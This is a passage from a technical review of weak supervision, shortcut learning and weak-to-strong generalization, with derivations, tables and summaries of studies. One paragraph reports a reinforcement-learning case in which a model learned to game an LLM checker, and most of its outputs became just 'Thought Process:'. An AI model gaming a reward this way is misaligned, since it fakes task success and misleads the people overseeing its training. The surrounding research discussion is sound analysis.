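On four of the six tasks, choosing labels by ordinary confidence was worse than using all of them. It lowered accuracy by 27 points on the 26-topic NYT task. Seed deletion was better than using all the labels on five tasks. The gain was between 4 and 9 points on four of them, but only 0.4 points on AG-News, which is within the variation between runs. Seed deletion fell short of the ideal case on every task, so it did not expose all the errors.

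### Deleting words at random

Seed deletion requires a list of the seed words, which a trainer may not have. Dong and colleagues therefore also tried deleting most of the words in each document at random. A document usually contains only one or two seed words and many others that indicate its topic, so heavy deletion will probably remove the seed words and leave some of the others.

Suppose the trainer deletes each word independently with probability p. A document contains n_s seed words and n_c other words that indicate its true class. The chance that all the seed words disappear is p^(n_s). The chance that all the other useful words disappear is p^(n_c), so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − p^(n_c). Since the deletions are independent, the chance of both removing every seed and keeping at least one useful word is

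r = p^(n_s) × (1 − p^(n_c))

If p is too low, the seed often survives, and if p is too high, nothing useful does. Setting the derivative of r to zero gives p^(n_c) = n_s ÷ (n_s + n_c), so the best deletion rate is

p = (n_s ÷ (n_s + n_c))^(1 ÷ n_c)

For AG-News, Dong and colleagues assume one seed word and estimate 27 useful words in a typical document. The best p is then (1 ÷ 28)^(1 ÷ 27), or about 0.88, and r is 0.88 × 27 ÷ 28, or about 0.85. Deleting 88% of the words would leave about three useful ones on average, and 85% of documents would lose the seed but keep at least one useful word. At p = 0.5, r is only about 0.50 because half of the seeds survive. At p = 0.99, r falls to about 0.24 because most documents lose all their useful words.

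Longer documents allow heavier deletion. For the five-topic NYT task, with an estimated 462 useful words, the best p is about 0.987 and r is about 0.985. For Rotten Tomatoes, with an estimated 13, they fall to 0.82 and 0.76. These word counts are generous because they treat every word as a sign of the true class, except punctuation and common words such as "the". A single surviving word may also reveal very little about the topic. But when Dong and colleagues varied the deletion rate, accuracy peaked at a rate of about 0.9 or higher, and the best rate was lower for short texts, as the formula predicts.

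Random deletion did better than seed deletion on four of the six tasks, so removing the seed cannot be its only benefit. Training on many versions of a text, each with different words missing, may also keep a model from relying too heavily on any one word. Dong and colleagues separated the two effects on 20 Newsgroups. When they deleted words at random but always kept the seeds, accuracy was significantly lower than with ordinary random deletion, even though this kept only one or two extra words per document. When they removed all the seeds first and then deleted other words at random, accuracy was only slightly higher than with ordinary random deletion. Removing the seed was therefore an important part of the benefit.

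### Where deletion fails

Deleting seed words works best when the rest of the text still indicates the class. An article about computers contains plenty of other evidence of its topic, but a short film review may convey its sentiment in a single word. If that word is "brilliant" and it is deleted as a seed word, the evidence of sentiment is lost too. Rotten Tomatoes is the only sentiment task in the table and the only task where seed deletion scored lower than using all the labels. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the one-point difference is within the variation between runs. The seed words also labelled only 990 of the 10,662 reviews, so the student had little to learn from either way.

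A cue spread over many words is harder to delete. If there are 27 cue words and 27 useful words, the highest possible r is 0.25, because any deletion rate that removes all the cue words will usually remove all the useful ones too. Length is even harder to remove. Deleting 88% of the words from texts of 400 and 100 words leaves about 48 and 12. The long text is still four times as long, so the student could still judge by length after losing most of the content.

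Dong and colleagues found a similar limit. Random deletion did not significantly improve accuracy when they applied it to labels from X-Class, a method that assigns a document to the class whose representation in a pretrained language model is most similar to the document's. They suggest this is because the labels do not depend on individual seed words, and they know of no remedy that works for every kind of weak supervisor. The errors of a small model or a hurried annotator may be more like those of X-Class than those of a keyword rule.

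### Do students outperform their rules?

A student that has learned a mixture of cue and concept may still be more accurate than the rules that labelled its data. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this on eight rule-labelled datasets, training RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with ordinary fine-tuning and with four methods designed for unreliable labels. When they used true labels to choose the training settings, all the methods outperformed the rules. When they chose the settings using the rules' own labels, the students barely outperformed the rules, and the chosen settings were no better than random ones. Validation on the rules' own labels favours students that copy the rules, as with the film rule.

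A few true labels, sometimes only five per class, were often enough for choosing the settings. But on most datasets, training directly on the true labels and ignoring the rules worked better once there were more than about ten per class. *Weaker Than You Think* also reports that pretraining inclines models to favour broader patterns in language over the shallow rules behind the labels. Further training on examples that contradict the rules reduced the bias the students had inherited.

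BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards. The most relevant evidence on a larger student comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Disease Detection in Radiology Reports*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to identify 13 kinds of finding in chest X-ray reports. The training labels came from NegBio, a rule-based labelling tool, while a radiologist and another expert labelled 100 reports for the test. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real findings that are reported. F1 combines the two.

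| Labeller | Rule-labelled training reports | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before fine-tuning | 0 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama | 1,500 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Llama | 3,000 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Llama | 4,500 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| NegBio rules | – | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Llama outperformed the rules at first but then lost most of its lead. With 4,500 reports, its precision rose and its recall fell, which brought both closer to NegBio's. Wei and colleagues conclude that it had begun to overfit the rule-made labels. Burns and colleagues saw a similar early rise and later decline during training.

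The evidence is weak, though. A difference of 0.03 in F1 on 100 reports could be chance. The researchers also mixed in a second task labelled by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and increased it from 6,000 to 9,000 examples between the last two Llama results. The amount of data alone did not determine the score. In another test, Llama reached an F1 of 0.68 after training on 100,000 reports at a learning rate thirty times lower, so each training step changed the model less. Wei and colleagues did not compare NegBio's errors with random ones or score Llama separately on the reports that NegBio got wrong, so the results do not show which of NegBio's mistakes Llama copied.

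Few other published studies train large language models on rule-made labels, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the matched comparison by Dong and colleagues with one as the student. Recent research has more often used language models to write the rules or replace them. Huang and colleagues generated their rules with a language model but trained only logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the labels. But according to *Who labels best?*, a comparison of ways to label CT reports, many hospitals and other institutions still extract labels from radiology reports by hand or with rules, and developers increasingly use labels extracted by software to train AI models.

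More recent evidence that large models can pick up a keyword comes from reinforcement learning. Besides the "python" experiments, Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which nobody planted the fault. A language model served as the checker and tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase. After training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Unlike a student of keyword-labelled text, though, that model could write the rewarded words itself.

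## Why would a student prefer the concept to a better-fitting cue?

The word "brilliant" fits the film rule's labels far better than sentiment does. But a network can pick out some features almost at once and others only after many training steps, which affects what it learns. Researchers call such built-in tendencies inductive biases. If pretraining has made sentiment easier to use than the word, a student might learn sentiment even though it fits the labels less well.

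### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. Under the film rule, the word has a predictivity of 100% and sentiment has 80%. The availability of each depends on the student.

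To vary the two quantities independently, the researchers generated artificial data. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for a "core" feature and one for a "shortcut" feature. Each number is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at μ when the label is +1 and at −μ when it is −1. The larger μ is, the more often the number's sign matches the label. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 0.84 gives 80%. The researchers then wrote both numbers into a list of 100 input values, multiplying each by an amplification factor. More amplification makes a feature more available, as when an object fills more of a photograph. Passing the feature through extra nonlinear layers first makes it less available, because the model has to undo them.

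Even an optimal classifier would give the shortcut some weight, since it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the optimal classifier did. The core feature always predicted 90% of the labels. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, networks relied on it too much. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut predicted 85% of the labels and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, and the bias towards it grew as the researchers added layers.

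The bias also depended on the type of network. A linear network, which computes only weighted sums, was relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, was enough to produce a clear bias.

Hermann and colleagues explain the contrast with a mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks. They calculate how much a network's output depends on the scale of each feature. In a linear network, this measure is always equal for the two features. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product of amplification (a) and μ has more influence. A shortcut with a predictivity of 85% has a μ of 1.04, so it would need about 1.2 times the amplification of a core feature at 90% to overtake it. The analysis assumes very little variation within each class, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its practical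 size.

The formula doesn't specify which feature is the shortcut. With weak labels, the cue is usually the more predictive feature, so high availability could instead lead a student to prefer the concept. The small supervisor's labels matched the word on 900 reviews and the sentiment on 800, so by the formula, sentiment would need about 1.5 times the amplification of the word (1.28 ÷ 0.84). Under the film rule, the word predicts every label, which corresponds to an infinite μ, so no amount of amplification would be enough. The formula is only a loose guide here because a word is either present or absent and doesn't follow a bell curve.

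Availability also affects what networks learn from real images. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird matched 99% of the labels. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier. Accuracy rose again when they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or taking away the background's colour.

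### What a network learns first

Highly available features are often simple, and neural networks tend to learn a simple rule even when a more complex one would fit as well or better. This tendency is called simplicity bias. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that models sometimes favoured an easy feature over a harder one that predicted the label better. Training also suppressed features the model did not use, including some that predicted the label perfectly, although the researchers could often partly recover them from the model's internal activations. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports a similar result on images, where networks relied mainly on spurious features even when there were only a few.

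A recent theory links this preference to learning speed. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. In very wide networks the kernel stays fixed during training, so the output can be split into independent components, called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue, λ, and the error in that component shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. Components with large eigenvalues therefore fit the labels first.

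Lim and colleagues prove that, in a linear network trained on clustered data, the components for larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. Suppose one cluster contains 80% of the examples and another 20%. Suppose also that their centres lie at right angles, each at a distance of 1 from the origin, and that the variance within each cluster is 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. By the time the error for the large cluster has fallen to 5% of its starting value, the error for the small one is still at 37%. This matches Nam and colleagues' finding that their networks learned the colour of the digits before the shape.

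The imbalance remains after training. In the same example, the finished network gives the two components weights of 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89 and 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67. If the variance were only 0.01, the weights would be almost equal, at 0.99 and 0.95. Lim and colleagues therefore consider Hermann and colleagues' assumption of small variance risky. Their experiments fit the theory in nonlinear image networks, where the shortcuts were less predictive than the core features but more available.

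The theory applies less directly to weak labels. In the film data, the majority cluster is the 800 reviews on which word and sentiment agree. Both features classify all of these correctly, so cluster size alone does not determine which one a student will learn first. For a network without pretraining, the word is almost certainly the simpler feature, because recognising sentiment requires knowing thousands of words and how they combine. A pretrained student already has that knowledge but may not use it.

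### How much pretraining it takes

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured when language models begin to use the linguistic features they have learned. They built 20 classification tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labeled 0 had neither, so either feature predicted the labels perfectly. Each test sentence had only one of the two features, such as an "ing" verb but no "the". A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, −1 means it always followed the surface feature, and 0 means it showed no preference.

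The researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They added the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model at three learning rates on nine control tasks and four versions of each ambiguous task, for a total of 3,471 runs. The control tasks tested whether a model could learn each feature when the labels depended on that feature alone. Most models passed, even those with little pretraining.

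The models trained on up to 1 billion words preferred surface features overall, although they could recognise the linguistic ones. Only the public RoBERTa leaned towards linguistic features with any consistency, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early but need far more text to learn to prefer them. They tested nothing between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the preference could change anywhere in that range. The public model was also larger than some of the others and was trained on news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

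The preference varied greatly with the pair of features. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", the public RoBERTa usually followed the linguistic feature, and no other model did so without help. This is encouraging for keyword labels, because the model could have detected the surface feature from a single common word. But the models strongly preferred title case (capitalizing the first letter of each word) to the linguistic features. They had little preference for sentence length, whereas Burns and colleagues' students quickly learned errors on long prompts, even though length only marked which labels were wrong.

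Later results show that the amount of text is not the only influence, since changes to a model's architecture can evidently make up for some missing text. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, used a reduced version of the same test. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), most scores were negative, as Warstadt and colleagues would have predicted for so little text. One exception was ELC-BERT, a modified BERT introduced in *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023). In the official results, reproduced in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023), it scored 47.2 out of 100 after training on 100 million words and 29.4 after 10 million, while another entry in the 100-million-word track scored 0.2.

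### A few true labels can decide

In the main tests by Warstadt and colleagues, no training example contradicted either rule. In other tests, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones where the two features implied different labels and the label followed the linguistic feature. These replacements were often enough to change what a model learned.

| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which linguistic rules began to win |
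|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already mixed at 0% |

In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against title case, the public RoBERTa needed only 10 examples in 10,000 (0.1%). The models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1%.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict how many examples a model would need. They measured how hard a feature is to extract by the number of bits needed to send its values to someone who has the model's representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately needs few bits. The target feature's relative extractability is the number of bits for the spurious feature divided by the number for the target, and it is close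 to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. The labels always followed the target feature, and the researchers varied the share of examples that contained only the spurious one.

The first experiment used a small network without pretraining and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contained a 2 but no 1. Another target, whether the first and last numbers were equal, was about a thousand times harder to extract. With that target, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

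Pretrained models followed the same pattern on 20 grammar tasks. The easier the target was to extract, the less evidence a model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models often learned it with no disambiguating examples. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards.

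More recent work confirms that a cue's frequency does not determine whether a model learns it. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned through reinforcement learning when to search the web and when to run Python code. A tag planted in factual training questions later increased the agents' needless searches on mathematics problems by 9.5 to 39.2 points. A tag planted equally often in the mathematics problems barely affected their use of Python. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in every correct answer. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, but on some mathematics tasks it stayed the same or rose slightly.

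### When the deciding examples follow the cue

All these experiments used true labels, so any disambiguating examples favoured the target. A weak supervisor's conflict examples are disambiguating too, but the film rule labels them by the word, so they favour the cue. They make up 20% of its data, 200 times the share that was enough to make RoBERTa ignore title case. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a pretrained language model on different shares of such examples, so the share at which a student switches to the cue seems to be unknown.

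The results of Lovering and colleagues suggest an answer if we swap the roles of the two features. A network only has information about which feature the labels follow, not which one its trainers care about, so we can treat the number 1 as the keyword and the number 2 as the concept. On this reading, the network learned the keyword from 200 conflict examples in 200,000. If a keyword is about as easy for a pretrained student to extract as sentiment, a similarly small share could be enough. A cue that is harder to extract, such as a small model's complicated mix of habits, should need more. But the study didn't test pretrained models on data where a keyword matched all the labels and a concept matched most of them.

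A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an ideal learner considers only two explanations of the film labels, sentiment and the word, and starts out a million times more confident in sentiment. To make the two equally likely, the word has to fit better by a total of 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. Its advantage is about 0.50 nats per review, the difference between the two students' losses, so the learner's preference for sentiment would be gone after about 28 reviews, only five or six of them conflict examples. With the small supervisor's labels, the advantage is about 0.18 nats per review and the preference lasts for about 80 reviews. If only one review in 1,000 were a conflict example, the preference would last for about 1,750 reviews, but those would still include only one or two conflict examples.

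A fixed preference like this only delays the switch to the cue, and weakly labelled datasets usually contain thousands of examples. A real student may still keep the concept if training stops early or the cue is hard to learn. The calculation suggests that a student's initial preference for the concept matters most when there are few labels or when the cue explains only some of the supervisor's errors.

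The closest direct test is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026). Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution compared with every wrong solution the error generator could produce. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

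When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiments, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. When all the errors for each type of problem came from a single false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% after a correction for solution length, so it showed no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood. In another experiment, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the score fell from 55% to 43% when the models could learn which wrong answer to expect. One narrower false rule was an exception, with a score of 55.6% for the correct solutions, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain.

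These models saw two contradictory answers to each problem, while a student of weak labels usually sees one label for each input. The models also had no earlier training that could have favoured the truth. The results suggest that the training objective does not create a preference for the truth when errors are consistent, so a student would have to get that preference from pretraining.

### Do larger models rely less on surface cues?

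If the preference comes from pretraining, we might expect larger models with more pretraining to resist cues better. Studies of fine-tuned models give this some support. *Think Twice* (2023) found that question-answering models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied less on biased features, though there were exceptions, such as the large version of RoBERTa on one bias. Shuieh and colleagues compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and say the larger ones may be more robust, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

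Studies of prompting, in which a model sees a few labelled examples but its weights do not change, often point the other way. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) planted shortcuts in the examples and found that larger models were more likely to use them. Models could pick up a shortcut that appeared only once. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, cites several studies with similar results and suggests that larger models learn misleading relations between inputs and labels more readily because they are better at learning new relations from examples.

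Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Models often assume it does when the two sentences share most of their words. This shortcut fails on "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer", which does not imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer". The last three columns of the table give accuracy on questions where a shortcut like this leads to the wrong answer. "Phrase copied" means the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, and "clause copied" means it is a complete clause from the first.

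| Model and prompt | Ordinary questions | Words shared | Phrase copied | Clause copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B, examples | 40.2% | 75.3% | 59.5% | 33.1% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B, examples | 59.1% | 48.5% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B, examples | 57.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B, examples with reasoning | 70.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4, examples | 83.9% | 99.3% | 71.3% | 92.0% |

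Within the LLaMA2 family, larger models did much worse on these questions when the prompt included examples. Without examples, the 70-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the smallest one on all three kinds of question, and the middle-sized model did worst on two. This doesn't fit Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more prone to shortcuts with or without examples. GPT-4 did far better than any LLaMA2 model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning restored much of the largest LLaMA2 model's accuracy, so it could often work out answers it had missed.

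Current models show the same sensitivity to the data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from similar questions and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. On MNLI, a dataset known for cues such as negation words, OLMo 3 kept 68% with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. On ANLI, whose annotators wrote questions to fool strong models, it kept 14% and 19%. Size made little difference between these two models, which had the same training data. All eight language models in the study also did better on new questions in MNLI's style than on new questions that avoided its cues.

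Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar amounts on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution about this result because it comes from one model and 400 questions per task. The test also shows that models can use the cues when the nouns are missing, but not that they rely on them when the sentence is complete.

Some prompts leave the task ambiguous, much as the labels did for RoBERTa. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 examples whose labels could stand for either sentiment or topic, and it tended to choose sentiment. For a model like that, sentiment might be available enough to compete with a keyword. But *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) found that models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters both did worse with examples that fitted several rules than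 with examples that fitted only one, and adding more examples generally widened the gap.

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), each sentence had two features that could determine its label, such as whether it mentioned an animal and whether it mentioned an outdoor place. With up to 20 examples, only models that combined large size with training on human feedback identified the right feature more often than people did. In smaller models, the same feedback training made the results worse. Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned ordinary language models on a small number of ambiguous prompts with the intended answers. This greatly improved their performance on unseen ambiguous tasks, while fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts did not. Developers can therefore partly teach a preference for the intended feature before a student sees weak labels, although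 the answers used to teach it in this study were correct.

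## Which supervisor errors does training pass on?

Students copy some of a supervisor's errors and correct others. Theorists have offered two explanations for which errors they copy. In the first, a student corrects a wrong label if copying it would also mean making mistakes on similar inputs. In the second, a student copies only the errors that its internal features can express.

### Errors that similar inputs expose

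Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) developed the first explanation in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They begin by choosing which inputs count as neighbours, such as a text and its paraphrases. A student is robust at an input if it gives that input and all its neighbours the same answer.

Suppose the film rule's 200 mistakes are divided evenly between favourable and unfavourable reviews. Of the 500 favourable reviews, 400 contain "brilliant" and have the right label, while 100 lack the word and have the wrong one. Paraphrasing "a brilliant film" as "a superb film" turns a review that the rule labels correctly into one that it labels wrongly. A robust student has to give both versions the same answer, so if it copied the wrong label on one, it would contradict the right label on the other.

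The argument needs enough connections between rightly and wrongly labelled inputs. Within one true class, call the rightly labelled inputs good and the wrongly labelled ones bad. If U is a set of good inputs and N(U) is the set of all their neighbours, the expansion condition is

P(N(U) | bad) > c × P(U | good)

If U contains half of the good inputs, for example, its neighbours must include more than a fraction c ÷ 2 of the bad ones. The condition has to hold only for sets above a minimum size that some available student would classify correctly and robustly.

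Let α be the supervisor's error rate in the class, which must be below one half. Let D be the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the weak labels, and R the share on which it is not robust. If the condition holds and D and R are small enough, Lang and colleagues prove that

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αR ÷ (1 − 2α)

Without the condition, we would know only that the error is at most D + α. A student that reads sentiment perfectly disagrees with the film rule on 20% of favourable reviews. If the student is fully robust and c is 0.9, the bound is 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35), or 13%, compared with 40% without the condition. This bound is loose, since the student's actual error is zero, but it is below the rule's 20% error rate. A tighter version of the formula gives about 5%.

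### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tried this on IMDb film reviews with a rule much like the one used here. It marks a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise abstains. The student was a linear classifier trained on fixed embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that converts a text into a list of numbers. They generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and with GPT-4, which they asked to paraphrase a review and include the keyword for its true sentiment.

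| True sentiment | Measured c | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with the rule | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The bound correctly separated the two cases. The student also learned to classify reviews the rule had abstained on, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

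This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one rule and two classes. Finding the true value of c would require checking far too many sets, so the researchers retrained the student on different samples and used the lowest value they found. The real c could be lower, which would make the bounds too optimistic. They also calculated the bounds from the other figures in the table, which include no measure of robustness. Any lapse in robustness would raise the bounds.

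### Does the theorem cover the film rule?

The theorem suggests that a student could correct the film rule's errors, but it doesn't imply that a strong student will. A student that relies on the word "brilliant" is not robust, because its answer changes when a paraphrase drops the word, so the bound doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't rule out training such a student, and ordinary training rewards a close fit to the labels whether or not the student is robust.

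Lang and colleagues also argue that the expansion condition fails if any available student can match every weak label. For example, a student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on anything else. The SentenceBERT student could not do this with its fixed embeddings, as its disagreement with the rule shows. A large network that can adjust all its weights could presumably detect one word easily. Lang and colleagues say a richer set of possible students may reduce expansion for this reason, so greater capability can weaken the guarantee.

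The theorem is even less useful when the supervisor labels every long answer correct and every short one incorrect. Suppose neighbours are edits that preserve length. A correct long answer, which has the right label, then never has a correct short answer, which has the wrong one, as a neighbour. So c is zero, which means that similar inputs do nothing to expose the shortcut, and the bound for a fully robust student is just D + α. A student that judges by length is fully robust and has a D of zero, and its error is exactly the supervisor's, α.

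We could instead count summaries and padded versions as neighbours, since the theorem allows any definition. Long and short answers would then be connected, but a student that judged by length would no longer be robust, which is the same problem we had with the film rule. The theorem can help only if the student already treats a long answer and its summary alike. It doesn't explain why a student would do so, though pretraining is the obvious candidate.

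### Training as a projection

The second explanation comes from geometry. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) study tasks with numerical answers and measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. Their student has fixed features from pretraining, and the weak labels affect only how it weights and adds those features.

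We can treat each possible way of answering the task as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The students that training could produce form a flat surface, because they are all weighted sums of the same features. With unlimited data, training finds the point on this surface closest to the supervisor, which is the supervisor's perpendicular projection onto the surface.

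If the truth also lies on the floor, the supervisor, student and truth form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem,

supervisor's error = student's error + misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the weak labels. The student's gain is therefore exactly the amount by which it fails to fit its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues prove a more general version for any convex set of students, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. The gain is then at least as large as the misfit.

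In experiments with artificial data and with predictions of molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit. In one test, eight copies of the same pretrained student each learned from a different supervisor's labels. The copy for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was smallest also had the lowest true error.

But a large misfit is not always a good sign. When the researchers sharply cut the pretraining data, an eight-layer network learned worse features than a two-layer one, and the larger network lost accuracy by disagreeing with the smaller one. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the quality of a model's features should determine which model counts as strong.

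### The part of an error that gets through

The truth may also lie partly beyond the student's reach. Write f for the true answers and e for the supervisor's error, so the weak labels are f + e. Let P pick out the part of any function that the student can represent, and Q the part that it cannot, so that f = Pf + Qf. Trained on the weak labels, the student learns Pf + Pe. Its error is

(Pf + Pe) − f = Pe − Qf

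These two parts are at right angles, because one lies within the student's features and the other lies outside them. Their squares therefore add up, with ‖ ‖² standing for the average square:

student's error = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

supervisor's error = ‖Qe‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The first part of the student's error, ‖Qf‖², would remain even with true labels. The second, ‖Pe‖², is the supervisor error that training passes on. Subtracting the student's error from the supervisor's gives a gain of ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖², so the student beats its supervisor only if it filters out more of the supervisor's error than its own limitations add. Charikar and colleagues' equation is the special case where ‖Qf‖² is zero.

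This identity explains the student errors of 3 and 6 in the earlier example from Li and Cai. In both sets of supervisors, the error has one component of size 4 and one of size 1, and the student's unavoidable error is 2. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller component, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the larger one.

### A keyword inside and outside the student's features

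The same calculation works for the film rule. Let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let w be +1 if "brilliant" appears and −1 if it doesn't. The truth is s and the weak label is w. They agree on 80% of reviews, so the average of their product is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. We can therefore write

w = 0.6s + v

where v is the part of the keyword that sentiment doesn't predict. It is uncorrelated with s and has an average square of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The rule's error is w − s = −0.4s + v, with an average square of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Counting directly gives the same result, since the rule is wrong by 2 on 20% of reviews and 0.2 × 4 = 0.80.

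If the student's features include both sentiment and the keyword, it can represent the rule's entire error, so it learns w and copies every mistake. Now suppose its features include sentiment but not the keyword. The student cannot represent v, so it learns 0.6s, and its error falls to 0.16. Its answers are too close to zero but always have the right sign, so if we read a positive number as a favourable verdict, the student is right on every review.

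Real training may keep only part of v, for example because a penalty on large weights shrinks it. If the student keeps a fraction k of v, its answer is 0.6s + kv and its error is 0.16 + 0.64k². On a conflict example, v = −1.6s, so the student's answer is (0.6 − 1.6k)s, which has the right sign only if k is below 0.375.

| Share of v that the student keeps | Average squared error | Accuracy on conflict examples | Overall accuracy |
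|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0% | 80% |
| One half | 0.32 | 0% | 80% |
| One quarter | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |
| None | 0.16 | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the student's squared error is 60% lower than the rule's, but the student corrects none of the rule's wrong verdicts. Squared error can therefore fall while the shortcut still determines all of the student's decisions.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

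Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data alone cannot always show whether a student has dropped the supervisor's error or something valuable. They describe two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and students, but opposite truths.

Inputs have three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. (This v is unrelated to the keyword.) The student can represent u and z but not v. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v, so its student learns 2u + z.

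| True answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| u ÷ 2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −u ÷ 2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

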